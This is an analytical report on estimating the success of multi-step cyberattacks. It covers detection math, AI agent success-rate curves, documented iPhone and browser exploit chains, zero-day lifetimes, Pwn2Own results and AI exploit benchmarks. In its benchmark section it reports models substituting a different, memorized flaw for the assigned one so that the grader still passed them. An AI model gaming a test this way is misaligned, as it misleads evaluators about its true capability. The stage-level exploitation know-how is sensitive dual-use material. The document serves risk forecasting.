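Every failed try may alert the defenders. Let p be the chance that a try works and d the chance that defenders catch a failed one, which ends the attack. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens gets past the step with probability:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p is 0.7 and defenders catch half of the failures, the attacker gets past each step 82% of the time and completes all five steps 38% of the time. If defenders catch only one failure in ten, the attacker completes all five steps 81% of the time.

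Detection matters even more against less skilled attackers because they fail more often. An attacker who succeeds on 20% of tries would complete the five steps 19% of the time if defenders caught one failure in ten, but only 0.4% of the time if they caught half. That improvement in detection cuts the skilled attacker's chances by about half and the unskilled attacker's by a factor of 45. A cheap and persistent but mediocre AI agent would resemble the unskilled attacker.

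Lohn models attackers who keep trying each defense until they break it, after which they can pass it freely. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses, and each try has a 5% chance of working and a 5% chance of detection. Lohn calculates a chance of less than 5% that any of them gets through. This calculation uses the average number of tries, but with so many attackers, the danger comes from the luckiest, who need far fewer. With Lohn's numbers, the formula above gives each attacker a 51% chance of getting past each defense, and the chance that at least one gets past all 15 is about 99%. It takes 22 defenses, rather than 15, to bring this below 5%. Lohn's broader conclusion that a few more layers can offset an enormous increase in the number of independent attackers is still correct.

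These formulas also treat attacks as independent of each other. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders who discover an attack can trace it to its source and disrupt the attacker's later operations. Making many noisy attempts may therefore make an attacker's later attempts less likely to succeed.

### A half-life for AI agents

For many tasks, nobody has a list of steps with a success rate for each. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed using time instead. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled human, and it describes each AI system by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long a human would take. Its success rate then falls exponentially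 with the length t of the task:

S(t) = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀)

Here T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the product rule applied to very small steps. Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

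The curve fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which needed two adjustable numbers per AI system instead of one. A constant failure rate also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the data, reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

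Human results fit a constant failure rate less well. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would leave them with about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. The curve might also be misleading because it combines people of different abilities.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the proposal. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI system had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

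Longer tasks might also be inherently harder, beyond having more steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* develops this idea with a formula similar to the one used for chess ratings. It treats the agent and the task as two players, and the task's strength grows with its length. The agent's chance of success is T₅₀ ÷ (T₅₀ + t), where t is the task's length and T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

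The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The numbers come from the formulas and are not measurements.

| Curve | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 84% | 25% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 35% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| Bradley–Terry | 80% | 33% | 20% | 36 seconds |

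The curves are fairly close near one hour but differ greatly at the extremes. For a task four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is three times higher on the last two curves than with a constant failure rate. The 99% horizons are even less certain, and Ord now calls them "deeply uncertain." This makes attack chains hard to estimate, because an attack with dozens of steps needs very high reliability at each one.

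### What success curves can't show

When results from many tasks are pooled, the failure rate can fall from step to step even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose an agent attacks many networks, each in 32 steps. Half the networks are easy, with a 99% success rate at every step, and half are hard, with 81%. Across all the networks, the agent passes the first step 90% of the time. Nearly all the attempts that reach step 32 are on easy networks, so the success rate at that step is 99%.

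The example also shows that average step success rates can be badly misleading. Applying the first-step average to all 32 steps gives a chain success rate of 0.9³², or 3%, but the true rate, averaged over the two kinds of network, is 36%.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) worked out its consequences in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and showed that the Weibull fits cannot establish that failure rates fall during a task. When Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty, each with a constant failure rate, the usual fit gave a k of 0.53, which is lower than the value that had persuaded Ord.

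Running the same task twice can help show whether failure rates change during a task. If the rate within each task is constant, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, the task with the same chance of success is less than twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of falling rates. For nine of the ten leading models in the newer of two datasets, the main analysis pointed to rising rates. None of the ten showed this result when Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, so it is far from secure.

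The test also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is no harder than a task that takes one hour in total, which METR's data can't verify. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, and the failure rate can seem to rise during a task even when it doesn't.

### Whether earlier steps make later ones harder

Controlled experiments can measure a model's accuracy at each step of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures were errors in carrying out the steps.

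All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But the best of them in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, gave completely correct results less than half the time within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas the simple product rule assumes a single fixed rate.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models do worse in later turns because they have more text to process or because that text contains their own mistakes. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse than at the start even when the record had no errors. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The largest models had nearly perfect accuracy when the record was correct, but errors in the record still made them worse.

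The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Self-conditioning is therefore avoidable, and it may matter less for current agents that reason before acting.

Reasoning models could also do many more steps in a single turn. At an accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate were constant, these lengths would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. Small gains in step accuracy can therefore make a large difference on long tasks. But adding numbers is far simpler than attacking a network, where an agent has to choose among many actions and may get a chance to undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on their task necessary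 but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

A step can also become harder because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. The first 24 steps were identical in the 24-step and 48-step versions. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The drop was even larger for gpt-oss-20b when Zhao compared 48-step and 96-step tasks.

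Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level for short tasks. The experiments tested two small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may differ for cyberattacks. But an analyst who measures success on isolated steps could overestimate an agent's chance of completing a long attack, even with the correct number of steps.

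*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) argues that small errors in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how it uses earlier text, accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. The paper's formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on many but not all of the repetitive tasks tested. If this is right, multiplying a fixed success rate for each step could overestimate the chance of success on tasks much longer than those tested.

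A constant success rate per step can fit the data well even if the rate changes during a run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of task and found that a constant rate gave the best fit in 28 of the 36 combinations. Yet in the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Most of the models were old or small, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these rates are not a guide to current agents.

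### Evidence from newer models

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks, although the available studies cover ordinary computer work, not attacks. Huang and colleagues built 105 tasks in which an agent works at a command line through a series of segments. Later segments depend on what the agent did in earlier ones, and a run ends at the first failure. Six recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each completed fewer than half of the tasks. Huang and colleagues also found that tasks requiring both many operations and many sequential turns were substantially harder for current models.

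The software around a model can affect how quickly its performance drops as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which one event causes the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. These scores measure quality, not the chance of complete success, so they can't go directly into the product rule. But they suggest that a per-step success rate depends on both the model and its tools.

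Mistakes also spread from one step to the next. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analysis tasks, errors specific to long interactions made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. The largest group was wrong intermediate results that the models carried into later work.

Agents sometimes receive the information they need to recover from a mistake but don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents saw or wrote contradicted the mistake before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice and correct a mistake and then succeed.

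## What past browser and kernel exploit chains reveal

Investigators' published accounts of real attacks show how many exploits a chain contained, which ones attackers reused, and sometimes how long a flaw stayed secret. They contain very little about failed attempts, so forecasters can't use them to calculate the success rate of each step.

### Counting zero-days

Google publishes much of this record. Project Zero's *0day "In the Wild"* is a spreadsheet of zero-days that investigators have caught attackers using since mid-2014. It includes a flaw only if neither the public nor the vendor knew about it when investigators detected the attack. Google's latest annual review uses the patch date as its cutoff instead, so the two can include different flaws.

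Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, compared with 78 for 2024 and a record 100 for 2023. Of the 90, 39 were in operating systems, including 15 in mobile systems, and less than 10% were in browsers, a historical low. A record 43 were in business products such as network equipment and security appliances. For the first time, the team attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware and the exploits that install it, than to traditional state espionage groups. Customers of these vendors don't need to be able to build a long exploit chain to use one.

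Charrier and colleagues think stronger browser defenses explain part of the fall in detected browser zero-days. They also think attackers have become better at hiding, in which case browser attacks may have fallen less than detections have.

The number of flaws is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. Fifteen mobile flaws could mean fifteen attacks with one flaw each or five with three each. The mobile count rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025 partly because several chains contained three or more flaws, and partly because investigators recovered more complete chains than in the past, when they sometimes found only a fragment.

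It is hard to tell whether attackers are using longer exploit chains or investigators are recovering more of each chain. Suppose every chain has five exploits and investigators have a 60% chance of recovering each one. They will find three per chain on average. If their chance improves to 80%, they will find an average of four, and chains will seem to have grown by a third even though attackers have changed nothing.

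### Longer chains and single flaws

The 2025 review found that some attackers responded to better defenses with longer chains, while others settled for the access that a single flaw could give them. In one single-flaw attack on Samsung phones, the attackers exploited a flaw in software that reads image files, using pictures apparently sent over WhatsApp. The flaw gave them access to all the photos and videos on the phone, without control of the whole operating system. Google has not confirmed that anyone used this flaw before Samsung patched it, but the 2025 count includes two similar zero-days that attackers could exploit under the same conditions.

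In an attack tree for stealing someone's photos, taking over the whole phone and exploiting a single flaw in the image software would be two branches of an OR node. If every link worked 80% of the time, a five-link takeover would succeed 33% of the time and the single-flaw attack 80% of the time. A protection that added a sixth link to the takeover would not stop the single-flaw attack.

Hardening may also have narrowed the range of devices on which a given chain works. Every browser sandbox escape that investigators identified in 2025 depended on a particular operating system or piece of hardware, rather than targeting the sandbox in general. An attacker who wants to reach many kinds of device may therefore need several versions of the escape.

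### Documented chains

The table compares several publicly documented attacks. The number of links is the number of vulnerabilities an attacker would need against one device.

| Attack | Links | Stages | Zero-days and n-days | Reported users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Triangulation, iPhone | 5 | Code execution, protection bypass, full control, second takeover through the browser | 4 zero-days, 1 other | Disputed |
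| Two Chrome chains | 3 each | Browser, graphics component, kernel or driver | Not stated | Not stated |
| SonicWall appliance | 2 or 3 | Login bypass (if needed), code execution, privilege escalation | 1 zero-day, up to 2 n-days | Not stated |
| DarkSword, iPhone | 5 | Code execution, protection bypass, two sandbox escapes, privilege escalation | 2 or 3 zero-days, the rest n-days | Customers of a surveillance vendor, a suspected Russian espionage group, an unidentified group |
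| Samsung image flaw | 1 | Code execution in one system service | Zero-day use unconfirmed | Not stated |

The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation on its own employees' iPhones after noticing suspicious traffic on its office Wi-Fi. According to Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation*, the attack began with an invisible message and required no action from the user. After the attackers gained full control of the phone, they opened Safari in the background and used another exploit to gain full control again. Kaspersky counted five vulnerabilities, four of them zero-days.

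The operation ran from 2019 to December 2022, according to 9to5Mac's *'Most sophisticated' iPhone attack chain 'ever seen' used four 0-days*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023), Russia's Federal Security Service said that the operation had also affected diplomatic staff in Russia, and blamed the US National Security Agency. Russia is not a neutral source here. The attackers might have stayed hidden for longer if they had not targeted a company that investigates such attacks.

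The two Chrome chains in the 2025 review closely follow the three-stage plan from the first section, with one flaw per stage. The SonicWall chain targeted an appliance that gives employees remote access to a company's network. An attacker who already had a valid login session could skip the first link.

Only the last flaw in the SonicWall chain was a zero-day, and an attacker needed limited access to the appliance before exploiting it. Google saw attackers use it only together with the code execution flaw, which SonicWall had patched in March 2024. Installing that patch protected an appliance from the chain as Google found it, even while the zero-day was still unpatched. But SonicWall had released the patch without a public vulnerability notice, so owners had little reason to install it quickly.

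DarkSword is one of two iPhone exploit kits that Google described in March 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) lists six vulnerabilities, but two are alternatives for the first stage, so an attack on any one phone needs five. Of those five, two had been zero-days on older versions of iOS and three on newer versions.

The other kit, Coruna, is much larger. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes five complete chains with 23 exploits in total, which cover iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Five of the exploits gain code execution in the browser, two escape the sandbox and six escalate privileges. The other ten (43%) get past additional protections in the browser or the kernel, and a forecaster who assumed the usual three stages would have left them out.

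Google recovered the Coruna exploit kit in pieces. In February 2025, it captured parts of one chain from a surveillance vendor's customer. That summer, it collected several browser exploits from a suspected Russian espionage group before the group's server went offline. It obtained the full kit only at the end of the year, after criminals operating from China had put it on a very large number of fake financial websites, including one with a test version that left all the exploits readable. Because the most complete evidence came from the least careful of these users, published chains may not be typical of those used by more disciplined attackers.

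### Reused links

Attackers often share or reuse parts of exploit chains. The chains that Project Zero studied in 2020 had interchangeable parts, and so does DarkSword, whose two first-stage options lead into the same later exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group found at least three groups of attackers using DarkSword against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One of them, the suspected Russian group, had previously used Coruna.

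Coruna also contains an updated version of a kernel exploit from Operation Triangulation, according to a code comparison in Kaspersky's *Coruna*. Both used the same two kernel vulnerabilities, but that alone is weak evidence of a connection, because details of the flaws were public and anyone could have written a new exploit. The kit's other four kernel exploits share code with the updated one, and the developers wrote two of them after Kaspersky had exposed Triangulation, which shows that they reused existing code to replace exploits they had lost.

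Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that a quarter of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public. More thorough investigation and patching might have prevented them. When a patch fixes one vulnerability in an exploit chain, an attacker can sometimes replace it by looking for a related one.

Reuse makes chains easier to build, but attacks by different groups can then fail for the same reason. Apple had patched all six DarkSword flaws by the release of iOS 26.3, so no group using the kit could exploit them on updated phones. A model that treated the groups' chances of success as independent would underestimate how often their attacks fail together.

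The same steps can also have different success rates for different operators. One DarkSword user's software sometimes delivered the exploit for the wrong version of iOS, while two other users' software delivered the right one. A per-step success rate measured for a skilled operator may therefore be too high for a careless one.

### How long undisclosed flaws last

A chain stops working on updated devices if the vendor fixes any link that the attacker can't replace. Forecasters therefore need to know how long flaws stay secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-days that the US research organization RAND had obtained from a private group of vulnerability researchers.

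The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5. The group typically had a working exploit within 22 days of finding a flaw, so the exploit could remain useful far longer than it took to write. By a separate measure, outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year.

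A representative of the exploit seller Exodus disagreed and put the average shelf life closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

This disagreement matters much more for a chain than for a single flaw. If each flaw has a constant chance of disclosure, independent of the others, then with an average life of 6.9 years, a single flaw has an 87% chance of staying secret for a year, and five flaws have a 48% chance of all staying secret. With an average life of one year, these chances fall to 37% and 0.7%. If the seller is right, the owner of a five-flaw chain has to replace about five flaws a year.

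Ablon cautioned that the results from RAND's sample of exploits apply only to similar datasets, and would have preferred to compare several private collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the study measured when flaws became public, but many people wanted to know how often rival intelligence agencies found them in secret.

A newer RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated much shorter lifetimes. It examined 233 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2022, most of them from Project Zero's list. The median lifetime was 63 days for desktop software including browsers, 82 days for desktop operating systems and 91 days for mobile software. For ten flaws in companies' network and e-mail systems, the median was 510 days.

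The difference between 63 days and 6.9 years does not mean that lifetimes collapsed. Tierney and colleagues seldom knew when a flaw had first appeared, so they counted from the last major software update before its discovery. A flaw that had survived several major updates would therefore seem much younger than it was. Their sample also leaves out flaws that attackers have kept secret, which are likely to be the longest-lived. The earlier study used a private collection that included flaws that were still secret.

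Neither study measures how long a flaw remains useful after a patch. Criminals were using Coruna in late 2025, even though the newest iPhone software it worked on was about two years old. Attackers who don't need to reach a particular person may still find enough people running old software.

### The missing denominator

A success rate is successes divided by attempts. The public record contains many successes, but nobody knows how many attempts attackers made. If investigators learn of 80 complete attacks, those could have come from 100 attempts or 10,000.

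Detailed accounts of successful exploit chains don't show which stage stopped the failed attempts, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts at an attack whose three stages work 50%, 20% and 80% of the time, given success at the earlier stages. About 80 attempts succeed, and investigators who study only those will find that every stage worked every time. They would find the same thing if the stages worked 80%, 50% and 20% of the time.

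Research that never produces an exploit is even harder to observe than a failed attack. A team that spends six months looking for a sandbox escape and gives up leaves no trace on anyone's device, whereas a failed attack might alert a defender through a crash or a blocked message. Zero-day counts still leave out those crashes and blocked messages unless someone can connect them to a flaw.

The counts also depend on how hard defenders look. Stone pointed out that if all defenders stopped looking for zero-days, nobody would appear to be using them. In the 2019 data, attackers seemed to target Microsoft products about five times as often as those of Apple or Google, even though Apple's and Google's mobile systems ran on most of the world's devices. Some of that gap may come from differences in detection. Charrier and colleagues suspect that the 2025 count of 14 zero-days in routers, security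 appliances and similar devices is too low, because few of these devices run software that could detect an attack.

Google's provisional table lists no public vulnerability number for 11 of Coruna's 23 exploits, so a forecaster who counted only numbered vulnerabilities would miss them.

Annual totals can keep changing for years because of later discoveries and changes in who does the counting. Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) counted 58 zero-days for 2021. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) raised the number to 69, and *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) raised it to 106. By then Google had moved the work from Project Zero to its Threat Analysis Group, and Mandiant had joined the review. The 2021 count must have come down since then, because the 2025 review treats the 100 zero-days from 2023 as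 the record.

The total for 2021 therefore rose by 83% in two years without any change in what attackers had done. A forecaster would need to see a very large jump in these totals before attributing it to a new cause such as AI.

### What prices can add

Since attackers don't publish their failures, forecasters might use exploit prices as indirect evidence. Tierney and colleagues used offers from Zerodium, a company that bought zero-days, as rough estimates of the full cost of an exploit. These offers ranged from $10,000 to $2.5 million.

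If a developer's costs are known, an exploit's price can help estimate the chance of success the developer expected. Suppose an attempt to develop an exploit costs $500,000 and a working one would sell for $2.5 million. The developer breaks even with a 20% chance of success, so a developer working for profit probably expects at least that. But the estimate depends on an accurate cost figure, which outsiders rarely have. It also covers only the chance of developing the exploit, not whether it works against a particular target.

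Prices also reflect how much buyers want access to a product. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports the prizes from the May 2026 round of Pwn2Own, a series of hacking contests run by the Zero Day Initiative. One team, STARLabs SG, earned $200,000 for a single flaw in VMware's server software but only $40,000 for chaining five flaws in LM Studio, a program for running AI models. A chain of four flaws that escaped the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser earned $175,000. Dividing a prize by the number of links would therefore be a poor way to estimate how hard each link was.

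Contest rules also affect payouts. In Berlin, the first privilege escalation on Windows 11 earned $30,000, while the fourth and fifth earned $7,500 each. Phone exploits can still earn large sums. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that total for the October 2026 contest in Ireland.

### What contests can add

At Pwn2Own, researchers arrive with exploits for current products and have a limited time to make them work. The organizers publish failures and withdrawals as well as successes, so readers can calculate a success rate. The table below totals the results that Childs reported over the three days in Berlin.

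| Category | Entries | Worked | Failed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Windows and Linux privilege escalation | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| AI tools and server software | 32 | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| All entries | 49 | 36 | 8 | 5 |

The privilege escalation results come closest in this record to a per-step success rate. Contestants began with limited rights on a computer, as an attacker would after completing the earlier stages. They succeeded in 9 of 11 entries (82%), or 9 of 10 (90%) without the withdrawn entry.

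For browsers, the rate is 1 in 6 counting withdrawals and 1 in 3 excluding them. The sample is so small that almost any underlying rate could have produced it. With one success in three attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

The browser results also probably reflect differences in the contestants' skill and preparation. Five of the six entries attempted only the first stage, code execution inside the sandbox, and all five failed. The sixth was the four-flaw chain that escaped the Edge sandbox, a task that should have been harder. A forecaster who relied on these success rates alone would wrongly rank escaping a browser's sandbox as easier than running code inside it.

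Selection begins long before the contest. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that the organizers received a record number of submissions and admitted only some of them. Teams that looked for a flaw and found none had nothing to submit. If 40 teams had tried to build a browser exploit and only six had entered, the one success would be 2.5% of all attempts instead of 17%.

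Withdrawals are also hard to interpret. A team might withdraw an entry because the exploit was unreliable, because a last-minute update broke it, or because the team found a better use for it. Teams withdrew more entries than the organizers expected, and Trend Micro declined to speculate about why. The results are not a purely human baseline either, because every contestant the article's author dealt with had used a language model at some point, if only to write up the exploit.

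The contest also gives some evidence about how often different people find the same flaw. Ten of the 36 successful entries relied on at least one flaw that was already known, sometimes because another contestant had just used it. Nine of these were among the 23 successes against AI products, and one was among the ten against browsers and operating systems. Flaws may therefore stay secret for less time in new, popular software that many researchers are examining at once, although the numbers are again small.

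Contests also show that more unknown flaws exist than the count of detected attacks might suggest. Researchers used 47 unique zero-days in Berlin, according to Childs. For the Ireland contest, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) announced more than 60 entries, and *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports 98 unique zero-days. Together, the two contests produced 145, while Google counted 90 in real attacks in all of 2025. The comparison is loose because many of the contest flaws were in printers, smart home devices and AI tools that attackers may have had little reason to target.

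## How AI agents perform on single links

AI developers and outside evaluators now test how often an agent can exploit a flaw in a browser, a kernel or a similar target. Unlike records of real attacks, these tests include the failures, so forecasters can calculate success rates from them. Each rate depends on which flaws the testers chose, how much they told the agent, and how many attempts they allowed.

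### Known flaws in a browser engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. The agent got V8's source code, a short description of one flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit. It had 300 turns. A program checked for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and whatever it achieved in any of them counted.

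For three of the models, the table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage. Claude Mythos Preview was an Anthropic research model that the public could not use.

| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the engine | 35 | 13 | 12 |
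| Got past the engine's own sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each count by the one above it gives a rough per-step success rate. For Mythos Preview, the rates after the first stage are 90%, 95%, 60% and 86%, which multiply to 44%, or 18 of 41. The sandbox inside the V8 engine was the hardest step for Mythos Preview, and it stopped almost all of GPT-5.5's attempts. It is separate from the sandbox around the whole rendering process, so a complete success here is only the first of the three stages in a typical browser attack.

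GPT-5.5 reached the third stage on 13 flaws and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it on none, but a pass-or-fail test would have scored both zero. Counting the stages a model reaches gives forecasters some warning before complete exploits appear. GPT-5.5 did complete an exploit for one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's Codex CLI, where the average attempt cost $10 instead of $51.

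Less than four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Claude Opus 5.

These percentages include partial credit, so they are not the shares of flaws exploited. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts. Otherwise, the model gets credit for the share of the 16 signs it achieved. A model that achieved 8 of the 16 on every flaw would score 50% without completing a single exploit. Only the perfect score is easy to interpret, because it means Astra ran its own code at least once in each of the 41 tasks.

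### Recent flaws and memorized answers

The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and so are many accounts of how researchers exploited them, so a model may have learned some of the answers in training. OpenAI suspected this after one task in which Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw, and used that one instead. ExploitBench's program checks what the submitted code can do, not which flaw it uses, so it cannot reject such a substitution.

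Lee and Brumley tried to limit how much memorization could help. Their program changed details of the target between checks and gave no credit to 429 submissions that relied on fixed values. But a model can still adapt a memorized method, as a human expert would, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorization.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a second version because of these concerns. The second version contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI reports 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol.

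Memorization probably explains part of the drop from 100% to 39%, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to say how much:

- The new score measures complete code execution, while the old one includes partial credit.
- The new test includes official Chrome releases as well as V8 on its own.
- Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. If 8 of them were, a score of 39% would mean 65% on the other 12.
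- The old score takes the best of five attempts. The new one is probably an average, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which can't be a count of flaws exploited.

Sol's score also depended on the budget. OpenAI attributes the 5.5% score to the 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

For forecasting whether an agent could exploit a flaw in the weeks after its patch, 39% is the better starting point. The new test also separates the models more clearly. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old flaws and between 3.4 and 7 times as high on the new ones. The old benchmark had become too easy, or too familiar, to show how far apart they were. While working on the new flaws, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

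### Ordinary programs and the Linux kernel

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) uses a much larger set of 898 known flaws. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs code with rights the agent should not have. In the main test, it has one two-hour attempt and gets no partial credit. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret value that it can't reach by legitimate means, and an AI judge then checks that it used the assigned flaw.

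Wang and colleagues first ran the test with standard protections switched off, then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on. The table shows successes for the two best models.

| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
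| All | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The protections act like an extra link in the chain. Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws when the protections were absent and got past the protections in 29% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 5%. A forecaster who used the 17% figure to model attacks on properly configured machines would overestimate the success rate for this link by a factor of more than three.

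The AI judge also affects the success rate. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a flaw other than the assigned one. A software maker assessing how dangerous a particular flaw is should exclude those 69, but a forecaster should usually count them, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. Counting them raises the success rate without protections from 17% to 25%.

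OpenAI reports ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for Astra, 30.3% for Sol, 30.4% for a version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. The comparison dates from September and does not include Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and describes its cyber tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

The 17% in May and the 42.4% in September don't form a trend, because OpenAI used a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks and limited tokens instead of time. The time limit had mattered in the original test. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after the second hour, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped within 30 minutes. Specialized training can matter as much as a new model generation. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in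 vulnerability benchmark* reports an ExploitGym score of 39.5% for a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, higher than OpenAI's figure for the newer Sol.

### Unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system

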